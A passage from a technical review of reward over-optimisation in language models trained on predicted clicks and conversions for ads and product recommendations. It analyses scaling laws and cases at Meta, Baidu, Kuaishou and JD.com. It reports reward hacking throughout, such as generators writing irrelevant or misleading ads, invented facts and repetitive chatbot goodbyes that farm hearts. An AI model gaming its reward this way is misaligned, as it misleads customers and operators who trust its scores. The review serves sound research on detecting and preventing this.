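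A generator can raise its average score while staying close to the reference distribution by very occasionally writing texts with extremely high scores. Suppose the chance that a reference text scores above t is 1/t³, so one text in a billion scores above 1,000. A generator that writes such texts 1% of the time adds about 10 to its average score, with a KL divergence from the reference of 0.15 nats. Texts scoring above 100,000 are a million times rarer. Writing those once in 10,000 times also adds about 10, but with a divergence of only 0.0024 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of e^(−t) of scoring above t, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

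For example, a predictor trained on nothing similar might give an odd run of emojis an absurdly high score. A generator could put the emojis in one ad in 10,000 and leave the rest unchanged. This would greatly raise the average score without changing sales.

The theorem shows that such generators exist, but training may not find one. It does not require errors to be independent of true value. The paper also proves a more reassuring result that does require independence. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises true value without limit. The paper proves similar results for keeping only texts that score above a threshold. In that case, independent errors with a much heavier tail than the true value return the average true value to its level before selection.

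Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score another 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and only Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings, but using the best one 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Heavy tails therefore seem an unlikely explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on true value.

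They give an example with only light-tailed errors. True value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The predictor is exact, except on texts within one standard deviation of average, where it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Keeping the top 37% of texts by score gives an average true value of 0.74. Keeping the top 5% gives only 0.34, because the highest scores now go mostly to ordinary texts with large lucky errors. (The paper puts the limit under ever harder selection at 0. Direct calculation gives a slow climb back towards 1, but the fall comes first.)

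### A correlation that breaks

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on this kind of breakdown. It has two parts:

- A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy, which for ad text would be the reference model.
- Reward hacking occurs when a model optimised for that proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

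The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were bad from the start, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. It is also much looser than an earlier definition under which only a rescaled copy of the true reward was safe. The proxy may still be very wrong on texts that the reference model almost never writes, because those texts barely affect the correlation, and optimisation can then make them common.

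One of the paper's five test cases is a traffic simulator in which some cars drive themselves. The proxy is average speed, and the true objective is to minimise total commuting time. With ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. Cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so the motorway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited. The penalty on commuting time was about 25 times as large as under the base policy. The definition also leads to a remedy, which is penalising chi-squared divergence from the base policy.

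The definition of hacking is strict when applied to ads. Suppose the reference model's ads have a CTR of 3.1%, and training raises it to 3.4% and then lowers it to 3.2% while the predicted CTR climbs to 5%. This is over-optimisation, but it isn't hacking by this definition because 3.2% is still higher than 3.1%. Whether an ad counts as hacking also depends on the choice of true reward. If the true reward is purchases, a false promise of free shipping that increases purchases is not hacking. It may be hacking if the true reward includes only purchases that buyers would have made knowing the delivery charge.

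### Which assumptions fit click data

CTR cannot exceed 100%, so the true value has an upper limit, contrary to the reassuring theorem's assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed the case where true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are independent. If the errors have an exponential tail, true value rises as selection gets stricter, then levels off. If the errors follow a power law, like the 1/t³ tail above, true value rises, then falls back to the average of unselected texts. By their rule of thumb for power-law errors, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates, roughly equivalent to choosing the best of seven, could do harm even with a predictor that has a correlation of 0.99.

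Whether a click predictor's errors can be that extreme depends on what serves as the reward. The Bing predictor outputs a click probability, which cannot exceed 1, and a bounded reward rules out the unlimited scores in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues. Rare high predictions can still raise the average substantially. If the average prediction is 3% and one draft in a million gets 90%, a generator that writes such drafts a tenth of the time raises its average prediction to about 12%, with a KL divergence of only about 1 nat from the original generator.

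A Bradley-Terry score like AdLlama's has no upper limit. A 6-point lead over another ad means a 99.8% chance of beating it, and a 12-point lead means 99.999%. Pairs of real ads provide almost no evidence about which lead is correct, but a generator rewarded with the raw score gains twice as much from the 12-point lead. Converting scores to win probabilities would remove most of that incentive, but it would not change which ad best-of-n selects, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

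GRPO limits the damage from extreme scores by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of five, no text can have an advantage above 2, however high its score, which is too little to make up for how rarely such a text appears. GRPO still gives the full reward to a small error that recurs in every group.

A normal distribution describes the noise in click counts fairly well when they are in the dozens, but it describes purchase counts less well. An ad expected to bring 3.1 purchases will bring nine or more about four times as often as a normal distribution implies. The distribution of purchases is skewed, though still light-tailed.

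The least realistic assumption is that the predictor's error is independent of the true value. With clickbait, for example, a conventional predictor's error is largest where the true conversion rate is low. In theory, this kind of dependence can leave the true value lower than it was before optimisation. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which errors are heavy-tailed and largest for the worst options, and selection drives the true value to its minimum.

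The tail tests by Kwa and colleagues covered models of human preference in chat, so they don't show whether click predictors have heavy-tailed errors. A company can check its own system without live traffic, because heavy-tailed exploitation would produce a few drafts with enormous scores among many ordinary ones. In the Bing results, most of the ads broke a rule without the phrase penalty, but the mean predicted click rate rose by less than a quarter. This looks like a modest error repeated across most of the output, which fits extremal or causal Goodhart better than heavy tails.

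## Measurements of over-optimisation in learned reward models

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward rises and then falls as optimisation continues. Paying people to judge enough texts would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead, and most later studies have copied this design.

The stand-in, which the researchers call the gold model, has 6 billion parameters and was trained on people's choices between answers to written instructions. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers, and the researchers marked the answer with the higher gold score as the winner. They labelled 100,000 comparisons this way, kept 10,000 for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the generator's answers against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score. In an ad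 system, the proxy would be the click predictor and the gold score would be the true CTR.

One of their questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-n picked these answers:

| n | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
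| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as n grows. The gold score fluctuates on a single question, but its average over many questions rose smoothly and then fell.

### The two laws

Simple formulas fit these average curves well. They use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, because KL behaves like a squared distance. R is the average gain in gold score over the reference model:

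- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it.

The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β)

and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope of αd − βd log d is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

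d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gain there is βd. Past the peak, best-of-n has lost its whole gain by the time d doubles, which means four times the KL. Under the reinforcement-learning law, d has to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 7.4 times the KL.

Suppose a company picks the best of 30 ad drafts. The KL is log 30 − 29/30, or about 2.4 nats, so d is about 1.56. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (made-up values), the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 drafts, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. The best of 30 already gains 1.07, or 86% of that. With constants like these, 30 drafts would be safe and there would be little reason to write more.

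Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. They picked it from several candidates by how well it fitted the data, and it can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

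They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, which keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall. This is a problem for advertisers, because they can see only the predicted score unless they run the ads. For instance, the unpenalised Bing generator's high predicted click rate doesn't show whether its actual click rate had already peaked and begun to fall.

### What moves the peak

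Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the proxy's size, so nearly all the improvement came from a smaller β. The peak's position depends exponentially on β, so a small reduction in β can move it substantially. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

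More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out pairs, and proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

In a brief test of two sizes, the generator's size had little effect on over-optimisation. The 6-billion-parameter generator started with better answers than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is weak evidence that a much more capable generator would be no better at finding a predictor's mistakes.

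Surprisingly, the KL penalty, the standard safeguard, made little difference to the gold score at any given KL from the reference model. It only kept the generator from moving as far, which has the same effect as stopping training early. It also let the generator reach a higher proxy score at the same KL, which widened the gap between predicted and true quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

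### Over-optimisation with human judges

The gold model only stands in for human judgement, but the same pattern appears when people judge the answers. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained a reward model on comparisons made by 16 paid crowdworkers, optimised against it, and had crowdworkers judge the results. As the reward kept increasing, the optimised answers' win rate rose and then fell. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found the same pattern within a single PPO run. Human evaluators judged the answers to be better after 79 steps but much worse by step 158, although the proxy reward had risen throughout.

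*AlpacaFarm* also tested language models in place of the crowdworkers. There was no over-optimisation when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training labels and the final judgements. It returned with a mix of 13 simulated judges and some labels flipped at random, and it seemed to be present with the random flips alone. The paper suggests that inconsistent labels may make the reward model worse. A crowdworker's label disagreed with a majority vote about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4.

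If a company tests its ad generator against a simulated audience that is too consistent, it could conclude that training can safely go on much longer than it can with real customers.

### Training without a separate predictor

Advertisers with pairs of tested ads might think of skipping the predictor. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on the pairs themselves. It replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with

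β × log(probability under the generator / probability under the reference model)

and fits the generator so that winners score higher than losers. There is no separate model to exploit, but the generator now doubles as its own predictor.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that generators trained with DPO and two related methods still over-optimise. They trained generators of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. The generators' win rates rose and then fell as their KL divergence from the reference model increased. When the generators were allowed to move far from the reference model, most did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

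The reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates about twice as closely as a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, which is essentially the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning law. The rise and fall in win rates is therefore well supported here, but the exact formula isn't.

The pairs don't cover most possible texts. Suppose ad A beat ad B in one test, B beat A in another, and nobody tested ad C. The DPO loss is at its minimum if the generator writes A and B half the time each, but also if it writes only C. In a toy problem, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO and the related methods shifted substantial probability to outputs missing from the data.

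In these experiments, the smallest generator, with 1 billion parameters, over-optimised almost immediately, while the one with 6.9 billion was more robust. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists this result beside the earlier finding that generator size had only a weak effect. The two results may not conflict, because under DPO a larger generator is also a larger predictor, and larger predictors were also more robust in the earlier experiments.

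### Retraining in rounds

A natural remedy is to collect labels on the generator's new texts, retrain the proxy and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies if a total distance d is split into k equal rounds, each with a fresh proxy. Each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so k rounds gain

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The improvement from k rounds over a single round is βd log k. The second round adds 0.69βd, and the fourth adds only 0.29βd. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

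Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the generator's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at high KL.

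What was carried over between rounds made a large difference. The best method was to train each new proxy on the data from all rounds so far and restart the generator from the reference model each time. Continuing from the previous round's generator, as the formula assumes, was the worst of the main options. With that method, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, because an over-optimised generator had lost much of its variety and was hard to repair. An advertiser who retrains on fresh click data should therefore probably keep the old data but restart the generator from the reference model.

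Retraining a large reward model at every round also takes a lot of compute. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update only a small part of the model at each step, with access to the generator's internal activations. They report better answers with little extra compute. But their new training pairs come from the reward model's own rankings, so the updates add no new evidence about what people want.

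### Choosing among more drafts

Best-of-n is easier to analyse than training. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four ways in which the average true reward can change as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They give a theorem that the curve never turns more than once. (They state it for any bounded true reward, but it needs another condition. If true quality rises, falls and rises again as the predicted score increases, the best-of-n curve can do the same.)

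A single turning point makes n much easier to tune. The researchers trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with 25% label noise, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward peaked, they could find the best n from a sample of answers with known true scores. In an ad system, those scores would have to come from real outcomes.

### How much data buys

The original experiments gave no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each possible text is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M comparisons are available and K is the KL budget, no method can gain more than

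σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of texts that are suitable answers to a given prompt.

M comparisons involve at most 2M texts, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and they provide no information about any other texts. Even someone who knew which of those 2pM texts was best would gain only about σ√(2 log(2pM)), because the maximum of n normal draws grows only in proportion to √(log n). The KL budget separately limits the gain to σ√(2K). It therefore makes sense to let K grow with log(pM), since moving further from the reference model brings no extra gain and risks over-optimisation.

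The theory might have failed in practice, because real reward models generalise to texts they haven't seen. To test it, the researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak gold score followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Plain log M fitted that proxy almost as well, at 0.990, but √(log M) did better in tests on the larger proxies. Growth proportional to M or √M clearly didn't fit.

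If the law held for ads, adding data would bring steeply diminishing returns. Increasing AdLlama's seven million pairs tenfold would raise the best achievable gain by about 7%, or perhaps 12% if only one text in a thousand were relevant to each prompt.

### Accurate judges that train badly

The experiment closest to learning from clicks uses votes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it was right 79% of the time. They used its labels to train smaller language models as judges, then used the judges to train models that write stories. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

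The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than the judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced writers with higher peak gold ratings. In one comparison, the reasoning judge's writer peaked at a gold rating of 803 (on the Elo scale used in chess) and then dropped to 501, while the other judge's writer peaked at 961. Some half-trained reasoning judges were less accurate than the fully trained one but produced better writers.

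This fits the looser link between accuracy and usefulness that Wen and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that reasoning itself is harmful, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. A smaller follow-up with a different model as the final evaluator was inconclusive. Still, a company that picks its click predictor by accuracy on old ads could end up with a predictor that is worse for training the text generator.

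### What carries over to click predictors

The same rise and fall probably occurs when predicted clicks train the generator, since it has appeared with human judges, with several training methods and with models ranging from millions to billions of parameters. But click data differ from the data in these experiments in ways that change the values of α and β.

The most obvious difference is label noise. Gao and colleagues used noise-free labels after finding that randomly sampled ones gave noisier results. In the earlier example of two ads with similar CTRs, about 36% of labels favoured the weaker ad. A rule of thumb from learning theory is that a label with probability q of being right provides about (2q − 1)² as much information as a perfect label. By that rule, it would take about 26,000 such pairs to match 2,000 perfect comparisons. For purchases, where only 53% of labels are right, it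 would take more than half a million. These figures are probably too high, because real data include pairs with bigger differences, which are easier to label correctly. AdLlama had seven million pairs, far more than either figure, but a single advertiser with a few thousand tested ads might have a predictor that has learned almost nothing.

Random label noise seems to make over-optimisation worse without changing its form. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with 33.6% of the labels flipped, close to the 36% in the click example. Peak scores still grew roughly as √(log M), although the fit was looser. Over-optimisation has also appeared with 15% noise, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports it with 25%.

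But click logs also contain systematic errors, which don't average out. The label noise in these experiments was random, so their curves probably make a click predictor look better than it is.

The training texts also differ. Most of these proxies learned from answers written by the reference model or a close relative, so the first texts they scored during optimisation resembled their training data. AdLlama's predictor learned only from human-written ads, and may have been wrong about the generator's style from the first step. KL from the reference model doesn't measure how far the generator's text is from those ads. An ad system could therefore peak earlier than the laws suggest, or decline immediately.

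Finally, the gold model is a neural network that makes mistakes. In the riddle above, it scores the pothole higher than the correct answer, the sponge. A proxy trained on gold labels tends to learn the gold model's mistakes, and exploiting them then counts as real improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, so it can't detect the kind of harm done by a false promise of free shipping.

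## What happened in systems trained on predicted clicks and conversions

Several companies have found that their generators' text got worse while the predicted score kept rising. Most fixed the problem before release and never showed customers the worst texts, so it is unclear whether customers would have clicked as often as predicted. Systems that recommend products provide clearer evidence, because researchers can hide a customer's latest choice and check whether the generator still finds it.

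### AdLlama

AdLlama is part of the tool advertisers use to set up Facebook ads. An advertiser types a text, the generator suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. The tool's first generator, launched in November 2023, was trained only to imitate rewritten ads. Jiang and colleagues took an improved imitation model with 7 billion parameters and trained it with PPO against the predictor they had fitted to seven million pairs.

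The generator tended to write ads that were too long, so the researchers subtracted a further penalty of α times the ad's length in tokens from the usual training objective. If α were 0.01 (a made-up value), 50 extra tokens would add 0.5 points to the penalty. To offset that, the longer ad would need at least a 62% predicted chance of beating the shorter one.

With the length penalty in place, PPO reliably raised the predicted score, but after a certain number of steps the ads still became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to over-optimisation and addressed it by carefully choosing which saved copy of the generator to release. They monitored training with a held-out predictor, trained on a separate part of the data, and collected a small set of human preference labels.

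A held-out predictor can expose errors that come from noise in one part of the data, but not errors common to both parts. The human labels instead help catch irrelevant ads. People can spot these easily, but are much less reliable at guessing which of two sensible ads will get more clicks.

The live test ran from February to April 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. About half got AdLlama, and the rest got the imitation model it started from. After adjusting for differences such as earlier CTR, advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher CTR (p = 0.0296). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

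The test shows that training against a predictor with only 57% pairwise accuracy can increase real clicks. But the test measured each advertiser's overall CTR, which includes ads that people wrote themselves. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, and Meta's delivery system favours the best-performing ones, so some of the gain may have come from having more texts to choose from. Advertisers also decided which suggestions to run, so they could reject odd ones before any customer saw them.

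Jiang and colleagues did not measure conversions, so it is unclear whether the extra clicks brought extra sales. They also did not test the rejected copies of the generator in live traffic, where the irrelevant and repetitive ads probably would have had a disappointing CTR too.

### RELATE

At Baidu, Wang and colleagues combined predicted CTCVR with several other rewards. Structural quality covers length and format. Semantic quality covers relevance, correctness and compliance with advertising rules. A diversity reward penalises phrases that recur in many ads. To see what each one did, the researchers trained five versions of the generator, adding one change at a time, and compared them after 150 steps:

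| Training reward | Predicted CTCVR | Diversity | Semantic quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural quality only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| + predicted CTCVR | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| + diversity | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| + semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Full system (same rewards, some applied to single words) | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the CTCVR reward raised predicted CTCVR 3.5-fold, from 128 to 450 conversions per 100,000 impressions. The ads also became much more alike, and less relevant, correct and compliant.

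Baidu never tested these partial versions live, so nobody knows how much of the 0.450% was real. Most of the increase probably wasn't, because wording alone is very unlikely to more than triple sales when the best version of the same system improved on its predecessor by less than a tenth. Some of the increase might still have been real, because exaggerated and misleading claims can increase sales and the semantic reward discourages them.

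The drop in predicted CTCVR from 0.450% to 0.203% also doesn't measure how much of the higher figure was false. All five versions were trained for 150 steps, and Wang and colleagues argue that the rewards compete, so a generator that has to satisfy more of them improves more slowly on each. The full system's predicted CTCVR might have kept rising with longer training.

The last change in the table applies the penalties for overused phrases and risky words only to the words that triggered them. In the fourth version, the training program adds up all the rewards for an ad, so an ad with a high CTCVR estimate and one overused phrase can still score above average. Training then makes all its words more likely, including the phrase. The full system, which includes the change, did slightly better on every measure.

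The diversity scores warrant some caution because Baidu measured diversity with the same formula it used as a reward. As a more independent check of quality, human annotators compared 300 pairs of ads without knowing which system had written which. Each pair had one ad from the full system and one from a version of the language model that had only learned from examples. The annotators judged the full system's ad better in 49% of pairs and worse in 9%.

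In live traffic, the full system's CTCVR was 9.19% higher than Baidu's old production model's. The version trained only on examples gained 5.25% over that model, so reinforcement learning and the other changes added about a further 3.7%. These gains were in actual conversions, so at least some of the predicted improvement was real. The full system's predicted CTCVR was 59% higher than with the structural reward alone, but this can't be compared with the 9.19% because the baselines differ.

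### Notifications and chat replies

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, decided against using predicted clicks to train the generator that writes its push notifications for videos (Bie, Cao et al., 2025, *PushGen*). The company's click predictor reads two notifications for the same video and picks the one with the higher click-through rate about 74% of the time. Mentioning a pop idol or a specific number often raises clicks substantially. The researchers explored training the generator with DPO, PPO and GRPO, and concluded that training could amplify this effect until the generator invented facts about the video. They don't report how often this happened.

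Bie and colleagues kept the predictor only to choose among finished candidates in different styles. In a live test, click-through rate rose by 14.08% on the notifications that the new system rewrote. The gain reflects both the new generator and the choice among its texts. They also compared two sizes of predictor. The larger was slightly more accurate on past pairs (73.8% against 73.6%), but the smaller was better at choosing notifications for real users.

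The danger at Kuaishou could arise even when the click predictions were accurate, because a notification that falsely names a celebrity might get as many clicks as predicted.

The best evidence that predictions can come true while quality falls comes from a Meta chatbot, because the company tested its most heavily optimised version on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict heart emojis, which users leave on about 0.1% of the chatbot's replies. They trained three versions of the chatbot, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. In all three, the rewards for helpfulness and safety had a combined weight of 1.

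In the live test, hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the high one. Each version answered at least a million prompts, so the baseline should have collected about 1,000 hearts or more. Chance alone would move the difference between two versions by about 5%, so the 28% rise was almost certainly real.

But optimising for hearts also led the chatbot to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and its helpfulness scores fell. People often leave a heart when they end a pleasant conversation, so goodbyes and hearts often appeared together in the training data. Nobody tested whether the goodbyes caused any of the extra hearts or merely accompanied the chatbot's warmer tone.

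### Recommendations with a hidden answer

Some online shops use a language model to recommend products. Each product has a code of a few tokens. The model reads the codes of products a customer has clicked on or bought, and writes the codes of products to show next. Engineers can train it much like a model that writes ads, with a click predictor supplying the reward.

Researchers can also test a product recommender by withholding the product each customer actually chose next and checking whether the model lists it, which they can't do with an ad-writing model. The hit rate is the share of customers for whom that product appears near the top of the list, usually in the first ten.

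Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, ran this check at the Chinese retailer JD.com. Their click predictor came from the company's production ranking model and had an AUC of about 0.76, meaning it ranked a clicked item above an unclicked one about 76% of the time. They trained the generator on about 175,000 customer histories from one week and tested it on the following two weeks.

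With GRPO alone, the average click prediction for the top ten rose from 0.198 to 0.216, but the hit rate fell from 11.01% to 10.39%, and the share of codes that matched no product rose from 0.08% to 0.89%. When the researchers enlarged the training set, the hit rate dropped sharply as the generator exploited the predictor's errors. The extra data probably meant more steps against the same flawed predictor.

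To find out when the predictor helps, Xu and colleagues re-sorted the generator's top 50 candidates for each customer by predicted reward. On average, the hidden item barely moved, from position 15.8 to 15.3, because two large effects largely offset each other. Where the generator had placed the item outside its top third, the predictor moved it up from 30th to 19th. For the other customers, the published averages imply that it fell from about 5th to about 13th.

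Shuffling the candidates at random would produce part of this pattern, because it would put the item at about 25th on average, improving the bad rankings and worsening the good ones. But 19th is clearly better than 25th, so the predictor provides useful information about the customers who are difficult for the generator.

The researchers' remedy, AdaGRPO, trains the generator to imitate real choices on every history, and adds the predictor's reward only where two conditions hold:

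- The generator places the true next item outside its top third.
- The predictor places that item near the top, and places five items written for other customers near the bottom.

AdaGRPO raised the hit rate to 12.18% at its peak and 11.63% at the end of training, when 0.27% of codes were invalid. An ad writer could not use this method directly, because both conditions depend on knowing what the customer chose. The imitation part is easier to adapt. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) also uses it as an anchor against reward hacking.

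JD.com's live tests suggest that many of the predicted clicks were false. Xu and colleagues also trained a version that combined imitation with the predictor's reward on every history. Its predicted clicks were 21% higher than before training, and its hit rate was almost unchanged. In two weeks of live traffic, its CTR was 0.09% lower than the control's, a difference well within chance. In a separate test later that month, AdaGRPO raised CTR by a statistically significant 0.27%. The tests had different dates and controls, so they don't prove that AdaGRPO is better. A second ranking model typically sorts the products that such a generator proposes, which would shrink the live effect of any change.

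*GenRec* (2026), also from JD.com, reports a similar result. Without the full system's gate on the reward, GRPO raised the predicted reward for the top ten from 0.152 to 0.161, but the hit rate in the top 50 fell from 71.9% to 69.8%. With the gate, both rose. Invalid codes also fell without the gate, from 5.0% to 1.8%, so malformed output is not a reliable warning sign. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to ranking models that score unfamiliar outputs unreliably.

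A falling hit rate doesn't necessarily mean the predictor is at fault. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), it can fall even when the reward is 1 for the product the customer actually chose and 0 for everything else. In theory this shouldn't happen, because with a KL penalty the ideal generator multiplies each product's original probability by exp(p/β), where p is the chance that the customer chooses it. A product can then overtake another only if its p is higher, so the top ten can't get worse.

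Unlike this ideal, actual training uses a single recorded choice instead of the true probabilities, adjusts only the products that the generator sampled, and changes a network that serves all customers with every adjustment. Any of these differences can lower the hit rate even when the reward has no error. Distinguishing these effects from reward hacking requires a control run with a different reward, which Xu and colleagues did not report.

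### The part of the score that ignores the customer

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such controls in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*. They trained a small language model to recommend beauty or sports products from Amazon, using a reward from a predictor that scores each product given a customer's history. Almost nothing changed when the reward was random numbers, but the hit rate rose when the reward was based on whether the language model named the true next product.

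The recommendations became less varied after training with the predictor's score as the reward. The number of different beauty products that came first in at least one of 15,750 test customers' lists fell from 1,317 to 837. For sports products, the number fell from 840 to 169.

The predictor itself is not this narrow. When it ranked the beauty catalogue directly, it put 3,407 different products first. To explain the difference, Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

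score = product's average score over all customers + this customer's deviation from that average

Suppose a shop sells a popular shampoo, with an average score of 3, and a beard oil, with an average of 2. The last two columns subtract these averages:

| Customer | Shampoo | Beard oil | Shampoo, centred | Beard oil, centred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| B | 3.25 | 1.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
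| C | 2.75 | 2.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| D | 2.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |

The narrowing probably happens like this:

1. The generator proposes both products to all four customers. The shampoo scores higher for A, B and C, and the beard oil scores higher for D.
2. Training makes the shampoo more likely for three customers and the beard oil more likely for one.
3. All these updates change the same network. Making the shampoo more likely for everyone requires no information about the customer, whereas making the beard oil more likely only for D requires the network to recognise what is different about D's history.
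4. The generator starts to propose the shampoo to everyone, including D. It samples the beard oil less often, so training has fewer chances to correct the mistake.

Subtracting each product's average score removes the shampoo's overall advantage. The shampoo now scores higher for customers A and B, and the beard oil scores higher for C and D, so the generator can raise its reward only by telling the customers apart.

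The experiments suggest that rewarding a product's average score reduces the number of products that ever come first. When Li and colleagues rewarded only the average, 32 beauty products and 15 sports products ever came first, compared with 1,830 and 699 when they rewarded only the deviation. Doubling the weight of the average in the original score cut the beauty figure from 837 to 358, while making the KL penalty ten times as strong raised it only from 837 to 847.

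Accuracy did not always fall much when variety did. For beauty products, the top-ten hit rate fell only slightly, from 8.51% to 8.43%. For sports products it fell from 4.73% to 4.18%, and among customers whose hidden product was moderately popular it fell by more than half, from 1.23% to 0.54%. An overall hit rate can greatly understate the damage, because a generator that recommends popular products to everyone still scores many hits.

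The correction had mixed effects on accuracy too. Subtracting the average lowered the hit rate for beauty products to 8.13% but raised it for sports products to 4.33%. Then dividing the result by how much each product's score varies between customers raised the sports hit rate to 4.64%, and 1,652 different sports products ranked first for at least one customer.

Most of these results come from a predictor trained to guess the next product. Li and colleagues also tried one built like a click predictor, which estimates a separate yes or no for each product. When used as the reward, it did the most damage of the four types they tested. Only 281 beauty products and 43 sports products ranked first, and the hit rates fell to 7.02% and 3.52%. However, its "no" examples were drawn at random from the catalogue, so it would have learned a lot about general popularity. A predictor trained on products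 that people saw and ignored might be less extreme.

A phrase in an ad could have the same effect as the shampoo. If "free shipping" scores well for almost every product, the generator may learn to put it in almost every ad. This could explain the loss of diversity at Baidu and the many ads containing "official" and "free" in the Bing experiment. Subtracting a phrase's average score over all products might help with ads too, although Li and colleagues tested this only on product recommendations.

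### GPR

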